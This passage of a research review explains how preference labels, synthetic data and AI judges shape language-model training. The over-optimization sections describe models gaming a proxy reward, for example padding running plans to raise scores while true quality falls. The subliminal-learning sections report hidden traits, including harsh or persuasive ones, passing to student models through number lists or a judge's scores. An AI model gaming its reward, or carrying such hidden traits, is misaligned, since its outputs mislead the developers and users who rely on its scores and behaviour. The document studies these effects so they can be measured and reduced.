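| Always asks, single-turn labels added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can ask or answer, trained on examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Can ask or answer, double-turn labels added | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

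Zhang and colleagues found that double-turn labels raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn labels, which they summarise as a gain of 4–5%. But both models in that comparison always ask, and the single-turn labels came from an existing reward model that only ranked clarifying questions against one another. The comparison is therefore evidence that single-turn labels are bad at picking out useful questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such labels make a model stop asking, because they did not use them to train a model that could choose between asking and answering.

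Double-turn labels made models ask more often when they had the choice. Llama 2 asked on 56% of the test questions, up from 12%. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3% improvement over existing methods in accuracy at deciding when to ask.

The detailed results for Llama 2 are less impressive. It was 61.9% accurate at recognising when a direct answer would do, compared with 60.1% for the best alternative and 55.4% for asking at random at the same rate. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% at random and 59.0% for a separate model trained to make that decision. Part of the mismatch is intended, because asking about an ambiguous question is pointless if the model can't use the reply.

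#### Users who know the answer

The simulated users are a more serious weakness. In the test, GPT-4 played the user and was told which answer that user wanted. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints because they don't know the answer.

The results for unambiguous questions suggest that hints did contribute. These questions have only one accepted answer, so asking should help little. Yet Llama 2's F1 on them was 25.4 when it always answered and 38.3 when it always asked after double-turn training. For all three models, the advantage of double-turn over single-turn labels was also larger on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. For Llama 2, it was 7.3 points compared with 2.5.

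Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models recover correct answers in general. But the double-turn labels may have rewarded clarifying questions that got useful hints from the simulated user. If so, part of the gain would disappear with real users, and the 2.5 to 5 points gained on ambiguous questions would be a better guide to the method's value.

### Rewards for whole conversations

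A double-turn label extends only as far as the answer to one clarifying question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to longer conversations in *CollabLLM*. For each possible reply, they simulate the next few turns with a language model as the user, then score the resulting conversation. The score rises if the task succeeds and if an AI judge finds the conversation engaging. It falls with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, so unlike the double-turn label, it penalizes questions for the time they take.

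One of their examples resembles the constructed case. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. One response provides the function immediately, but the function also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other contains questions about which method the user wants and how to handle errors.

An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the first response, which gave a program, to the second, which asked a question, because the first looked more complete. A score based only on task success gave both zero, since the program was wrong and the second response had none. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three more turns, the question earned a much higher reward because it led to a correct program. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it shows how a judge can reasonably prefer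 the reply that leads to the worse result.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to help write documents, using either rewards for the immediate reply or rewards that included simulated future turns. Training with simulated future turns produced documents closer to the intended ones, with shorter and more engaging conversations. This is more direct evidence against single-turn rewards than the AmbigQA comparison, because the models differed only in how the reward was calculated. But the immediate rewards came from automatic measures and an AI judge, not from annotators, and the researchers did not count clarifying questions in this comparison.

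In one study, 201 people on Mechanical Turk wrote a document with an AI assistant's help. Those who worked with the CollabLLM model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model, and took 10.4% less time. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, which suits a model that asks questions, so the results may not apply to someone who wants a quick answer.

Similar work has begun on programming, where *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about underspecified tasks.

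### Other reasons why models don't ask

Single-turn labels are probably not the only cause, because a model can learn to answer without asking before it is trained on any preference labels. In UltraChat, a public dataset of example conversations, Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of samples. In the AmbigQA experiments, a model fine-tuned only on clarifying questions always asked one, while models fine-tuned on a mixture of questions and answers asked between 12% and 43% of the time. The fine-tuning used no preference labels in either case. Developers should therefore expect a model to rarely ask for clarification if its training examples seldom show it.

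The habit may start even earlier. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to follow instructions without being trained to, perhaps because pretraining data contains many instructional articles.

Benchmarks give developers another reason to prefer models that answer. A test that grades one reply gives no credit for a clarifying question or for "I don't know". Many tests also use complete instructions, as Laban and Hayashi observe, so a model that never asks loses no points on them. A developer who uses such tests to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that asks less, regardless of the preference labels.

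Developers also write instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins, and these can change how often it asks questions. One such instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in the 2023 experiment. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues did not have access to Bing Chat's instructions, so the low rate of questions in its logs could reflect those instructions as well as the model's training.

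#### The cost of needless questions

Users have good reason to dislike some questions, so a low rate of asking may be partly what they want. In the CollabLLM study, the original model, when instructed to ask questions, annoyed one participant by asking "the same questions over and over". People who used the CollabLLM model spent 15.6% less time than those who used this version. The CollabLLM model also drew complaints, including one from a person who had to repeat information.

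Training a model to ask more can also make it ask when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues tested the CollabLLM model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages that people had marked as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The original model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall when less than about a third of questions are ambiguous, though missing an ambiguity may do more harm than asking a needless question, particularly before a long task.

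Asking more questions can fail to help even when requests are ambiguous. Ta and colleagues tested three models on product searches in which several products fitted the user's request. The models asked between two and three questions on average. After penalties for length and unhelpful questions, Llama 4 Maverick did about as well as if it had recommended a product immediately, and Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse.

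## What goes wrong when correct examples do not match the model or its users?

Correct labels teach a model only about the examples they belong to. A training set can still fail if its prompts differ from users' requests, if the model no longer writes the kind of response that annotators compared, or if an example response states a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining.

### Prompts that users don't send

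An annotator who writes a prompt usually puts the whole task into one message, but users often continue a conversation. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) sampled 1,000 real prompts each from 2023 and 2025 and found that 538 and 583, respectively, relied on earlier turns. For example, after receiving a running plan, a user may write only "shorter, and my knee hurts". A good response makes those two changes and keeps the rest of the plan. A dataset of self-contained prompts has no examples of this, however accurate its labels are.

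A test built from the same prompts will also miss the problem. Suppose follow-up messages make up 2% of a developer's prompts but 55% of what users send, and the model responds well to 95% of self-contained prompts and 70% of follow-ups. It will respond well to 94.5% of the developer's test prompts but only about 81% of users' messages.

The mix of tasks in training data can also differ from what users ask for, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they compared public datasets with their customers' requests. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) examined what people use chatbots for by having GPT-4 label the subject and task type of each user query in 94,145 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection. A developer can compare these labels with the training prompts, although ShareGPT contains only conversations that people chose to share.

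Having a model play the user is cheaper, but it introduces another mismatch, between simulated and real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sets out to measure it. The paper's instructions for the simulated user state that people make typos and "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort", presumably because models otherwise write neater requests than people do.

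#### Project Lily

The most direct way to close the gap is to label responses to real conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors hired to do this, based on instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. A contractor reads a user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then critiques and rates several ChatGPT responses. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, so the contractor can judge a response with some of the context the user had in mind.

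Labels on real prompts can still be wrong, because the contractor has to guess what a stranger meant. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. One contractor said the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory.

The conversations aren't a random sample of use either. The setting that allows OpenAI to use them is on by default for consumers and off for business and educational customers. The guide also tells contractors to escalate conversations that raise safety concerns or contain personal information, which may keep some of the most sensitive requests out of the training data.

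Users give up some privacy for the better match. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a model that removes personal details. The company acknowledges this filter can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short texts. The summaries of past use sometimes reveal where a person lives. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. When he asked whether OpenAI had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware notes that turning the setting off doesn't withdraw earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

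### Responses the model no longer writes

As RLHF changes the language model, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those annotators compared. Suppose annotators compared running plans of 50 to 300 words, and the longer plan in each pair really was better because it covered more. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by scoring longer plans higher. Once the language model writes 900-word plans, the extra words may add nothing useful but still raise the reward.

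Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with error-free labels. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then tuned language models to score well on the proxies.

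The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling to raise the proxy's score. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

To compare runs, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far the model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the responses the tuned model writes. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

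| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at which the gain is largest | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and the last two rows follow from the first. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results of runs with up to 60,000.

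Random errors in the proxy's scores can't easily explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy then has an expected gold reward 1 above average. Half the apparent improvement is noise, but choosing higher proxy scores doesn't lower the expected gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on responses outside its training data. Their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want, which would be a further source of error.

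Training the proxy once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, whereas training it four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Larger proxies also did better. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also affects DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also described DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

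#### Adding wrong labels

Real reward models are affected by both mismatch and label noise. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller open models and reversed 25% of the labels. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and tried three ways of combining the scores.

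Suppose four of the five reward models give one response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give another response a 1. The first response wins 1.4 to 1 if the scores are averaged. It loses −1 to 1 if each response gets its lowest score, and 0.68 to 1 if half the variance of the five scores is subtracted from their average. The last two methods penalize responses whose scores vary between reward models, and scores tend to vary more for unfamiliar responses.

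With best-of-n sampling, combining reward models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over using a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% with 25% label noise. With noisy labels, simple averaging still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

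Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the result doesn't extend to systematic noise, which would give all five reward models the same bias.

#### New labels for new responses

Labelling the tuned model's own responses and retraining the reward model on them directly addresses the mismatch. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate that covering the distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels before each, increases the gain in gold reward by βd ln k. At the distance that is best for a single round, the gain is βd, so using four rounds instead would make it 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times as large. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail when the rounds become very short.

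This is expensive because each round needs new judgements. Wang and colleagues, who sorted Anthropic's preference pairs with ten reward models, tried to avoid the cost by training a reward model on the old labels while preserving its ability to distinguish between the new responses. They reported consistent improvement over three to four rounds of RLHF.

The same choice arises with DPO, where developers can use pairs written by the model they are training or by other models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of the model's own pairs before training and mixes it with existing data. The model's own pairs cover responses it is likely to give. If it would write either of two responses from another model only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, doubling the probability of one relative to the other makes no difference to users unless the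 training also affects other responses. But the model's own pairs can't contain anything better than it already writes. If all its running plans are too hard for a beginner, the one labeled as better will still be too hard.

Experiments support both sides of this trade-off. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, which had no instruction tuning, did significantly better on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own pairs. The reward model that labelled the pairs also gave Qwen's responses much higher scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already followed instructions, did better with their own pairs. A weak model seems to gain more from good examples than it loses from the mismatch, while a stronger model has less to gain.

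The benefit of training a model on its own data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) held the training method fixed, varied only the source of the pairs, and found that a model's own data helps mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The source made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. One possible reason is that training has to correct a mathematics model's own mistakes, which rarely appear in another model's responses.

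### Facts the model doesn't know

The same correct label can teach a model different things, depending on what the model already knows. Suppose an annotator correctly answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County, Minnesota". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it knows. Otherwise, the example rewards it for producing a place name that it could not have worked out. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to give a plausible answer when it doesn't know the correct one.

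Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what such examples do. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, a large set of factual questions, repeating each one 170 times with varying examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, and highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of each kind.

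The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data. If training stopped at that peak, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned all of them. The table shows the accuracy on new questions, in percent, of models trained on a single kind of fact.

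| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, early stop | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Known less reliably | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes on facts it did not know, the model got wrong nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. The most useful examples were facts that the model sometimes got right, rather than those it knew best, perhaps because training on less certain facts gave it practice in recalling them. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were not in the training data. Learning where places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

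#### Learned guessing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues take the spread to other kinds of question as a sign that the model learned to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. But their main measure is accuracy, which also falls if the model forgets. In the experiment where half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training. The model answered every test question at both points, so the new errors came from worse answers rather than a greater willingness to answer.

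Changing the labels gives better evidence that models learn to guess. Gekhman and colleagues kept the same questions but replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the original labels. Training past that point no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered. The label on an unknown fact therefore influences whether a model admits ignorance on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that models respond to unknown questions the way their fine-tuning examples responded to unknown facts.

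Forgetting could still explain the loss of accuracy, since a model that learns to write "I don't know" has no new facts to store. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the effect of forgetting from that of learning to guess. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They argue that if the harm came from learning to guess, both kinds of place should cause equal harm, because the model knows neither.

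They were not. With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points from its peak, and random identifiers by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
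| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They measure similarity as the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. For example, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because it represents the two names similarly.

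In their theory, interference grows with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared similarity. Using the similarities in the table, this formula predicts that a million random identifiers would be at least 20 times as disruptive as 10,000 realistic names, but the identifiers did less harm. Language models often represent even unrelated words as somewhat similar, so the 0.45 may mostly reflect what all names share. The experiment is good evidence that similarity matters, but the formula needs a better measure of it.

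The experiment also doesn't rule out learned guessing. A habit of guessing about unfamiliar cities might not apply to strings that look nothing like cities. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model already knew, whereas a guessing habit would show most clearly on questions it can't answer. The evidence therefore favours interference as the cause of new errors on known facts. The "I don't know" experiment shows that a model also learns from labels when to answer. None of these experiments shows that training on correct answers to unknown facts makes a model guess more than training on correct answers to known facts, since both kinds of example always contain an answer.

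"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. Dang and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about other people, some of whom were new to the models. When every example of one kind of fact, such as university subjects, was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data included no known facts of the same kind. The models paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding wording. Adding a few known facts at the end of training largely reversed the damage, even for people not in those examples, so the models must still have stored much of what they seemed to have forgotten.

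The harm is smaller with ordinary fine-tuning data, which mixes facts with other content. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where it started. Penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy left accuracy 3.1 points above the start, with slightly better responses to instructions. Updating only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, left accuracy 4.3 points above the start, but the responses improved less.

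## What changes when a model writes the responses or the labels?

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 training examples but can afford only a few hundred from people. A strong model can supply the rest. The developer shows it some of the human examples, and it writes new prompts like them, then one or more responses to each. A filter removes duplicates and broken text, and an AI judge picks the better responses. The developer then fine-tunes a second model on those responses, or trains it on the judge's preferences.

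Labeling with a model costs far less than paying human annotators. Annotators who earn $15 an hour and spend five minutes on each pair would cost $125,000 for 100,000 labels. An AI judge that reads 1,200 tokens per pair would cost between $18 and $600 for the same number, at the prices of $0.15 to $5 per million tokens that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) list in *Reliability without Validity*. A model can also write about subjects for which the developer has no annotators, and it applies the same instructions to the last pair as to the first.

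Its mistakes are just as uniform. When two people label the same pair, a disagreement shows that something may be wrong. A second label from the same model usually repeats the first, including its errors. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges and found that one, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts 99.2% of the time, yet differed from human experts on 19% of the pairs where the experts had a preference. The formula used earlier for two annotators would estimate Qwen's error rate at 0.4%, because it assumes independent errors and so doesn't work for a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

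### Errors in generated examples

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They started with 175 tasks that they and other colleagues had written. At each step, they gave GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated, and it wrote new ones, then an input and an output for each. A filter removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones, along with obvious failures such as an output that repeated the input. This produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples.

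One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

The filter could not check whether an answer was right, so wrong answers stayed in the data. Some faults followed a pattern. When GPT-3 wrote the input before the answer, its inputs tended to call for the same answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so a model trained on those examples could do well by always answering that there was no error. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write a matching input.

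Despite all these faults, training on the synthetic examples raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers on 119 new tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The same model scored 37.9 when trained instead on a similar number of human-labelled examples from the data behind T0, an earlier instruction-following model. It scored 49.5 when trained on human-labelled examples closer to the test tasks, and 51.6 when the synthetic examples were added to those.

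Before this training, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant and repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. A model can still learn what an answer looks like from an example with a wrong answer, which probably explains how such noisy data produced such a large gain. The gain is weaker evidence that synthetic examples can teach a model facts or skills it lacks.

### Style without accuracy

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether other models can learn to imitate ChatGPT from its responses. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of public conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's responses as equal to ChatGPT's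 or better.

But on tests with known answers, which covered factual questions, programming and broad academic knowledge, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. Training them on more conversations didn't help. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a numbered or bulleted list and a closing paragraph, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

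The conversations contained about a thousandth as much text as the pretraining data, far too little to teach a model the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers. A model can learn layout and tone from a small dataset because they recur in every response. Crowd workers with little time or expertise then see a familiar style and miss the errors, for the same reasons that annotators favour confident answers.

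Gudibande and colleagues found that narrower imitation worked. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the factual test, and training on these brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger model also helped much more than adding conversations. They advised building better pretrained models, and expected synthetic responses to be a useful substitute for human ones once a model was strong enough. The experiments date from 2023, but current open recipes rely heavily on synthetic responses, which is consistent with that advice.

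### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a preference that appears nowhere in its training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number in the right format, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these continuations and asked it about its favourite animal.

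In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Filtering out mentions of wolves could not have prevented this, because the data contained only numbers.

However, the effect depended on both the training method and the instructions that precede a conversation. It appeared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It weakened with too few or too many additional weights, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all of the model's weights. The 50.4% applies when the instructions were the same in training and testing. When the test had no such instructions, the figure was 12.9%.

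Nief and colleagues worked with small open models, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so LoRA may not be the whole explanation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) later reported that a trait can appear in the student as a related trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student in a chain faded only slowly in later students.

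#### Traits in a judge's scores

The student may not need to read the other model's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, and used GRPO to reward lists to which a judge model assigned high probability. The judge was a copy of the student's original model with a preference for one animal. They compared each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

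Of 48 combinations of model, judge, animal pair and type of list, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student gave almost the same answers as before when asked to name an animal. The shift disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, which is strong evidence that the scores transmitted it.

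They also report that when judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers picked up some of that trait. But they detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge came from a different model family than the student. The students had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the judge scored text by its probability instead of giving a verdict. These results are a reason to be careful about training a model with a copy of itself as the judge, but they don't yet show that ordinary AI labels transmit hidden traits on a large scale.

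### Training over several generations

Synthetic data can also lose information even when every answer is correct. Suppose 1 in 100 running plans in a training set is for people with asthma. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new plans, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new plans is for people with asthma is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If plans for people with asthma made up 10% of the original data instead, that chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

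Once a type of plan is missing, later models can't restore it, because nothing in their training data shows that it exists. The probability that the plans for people with asthma will have disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that under these conditions only one type eventually remains. The paper calls this process model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare cases and ends with output that has little variety and little resemblance to the original.

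"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it rewrite the whole dataset by continuing each passage, and trained the next model on the result. Over repeated rounds, the models became worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the second model wrote about St Peter's Basilica "in Buenos Aires", and the sixth about something translated into more than 100 languages. Later models wrote more text that the first would have found very likely, but also some that it would never have written, so variety shrank and errors accumulated. Performance fell only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

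#### Keeping the original data

If the developer keeps the original 100 plans and adds each new batch to them, the plan for people with asthma stays in every training set. Even if no model ever wrote another plan for people with asthma, the original would still be 1 of 1,100 plans after ten rounds.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect on accuracy for linear regression, a much simpler model. If each new dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If data accumulate, the newest batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its errors move the model 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the amount added in the first round.

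A third option is to discard the old data but make each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. Round i then adds about 1/i of the first model's squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the approximate squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
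| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Language models of up to 125 million parameters followed the same pattern when trained on simple children's stories. They got steadily worse when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, and a larger synthetic dataset only slowed the decline. They stayed equally good or improved when new stories were added to the old ones. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so keeping a fixed source protected the models even though humans hadn't written it. In a test with images of faces, adding new data to the old only slowed the increase in error, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

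Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions that range from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare cases. Under the first definition, adding synthetic data to the original data can cause collapse even when the error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that this can leave a model worse than training on the original data alone.

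These experiments are also a poor guide to most post-training, where a stronger model usually writes the responses and the developer selects among them. But the asthma example still applies to a single round. If the stronger model seldom writes plans for people with asthma, or the AI judge seldom picks them, the student will see few or none.

### The biases of AI judges

#### Position

The order in which two responses appear influences many AI judges. Norman and colleagues presented each pair from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far one position's win rate was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there were no ties, a difference of 0.192 would mean that one position won 69% of the time.

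A judge that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a difference of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on a set of summaries and found 908 pairs where its choice depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Long responses seem especially difficult. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

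Presenting every pair in both orders exposes this bias, and randomising the order stops it from favouring any kind of response. Neither method reduces a bias toward longer responses, because changing the order doesn't change which response is longer.

#### Length

Studies disagree on how much model judges favour longer responses. For all 21 judges they tested, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between a judge's verdict and the difference in length, and concluded that this bias had fallen sharply since 2023. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure. The correlations are also surprisingly low, since a judge that largely agrees with people should share some of their preference for longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in five languages, found that judges favoured longer responses by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. The gap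 was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured longer responses slightly less than people did. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the judge that will label the data, using the same instructions.

#### A judge's own answers

Some judges also overrate their own responses. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers, and found differences from −38% to +90%. A judge may score its own answer highly because the answer is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score with a separate, more trustworthy judgement of quality. The bias can extend to related models. In leaderboard data, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider, an effect that more data from the same judge would not remove.

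One cause is that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

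Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers to grade the others. These judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company. They also rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong, so they underrated more accurate models. Training on such a judge's grades would teach a student model the judge's mistakes and penalize the student for being more accurate than the judge.

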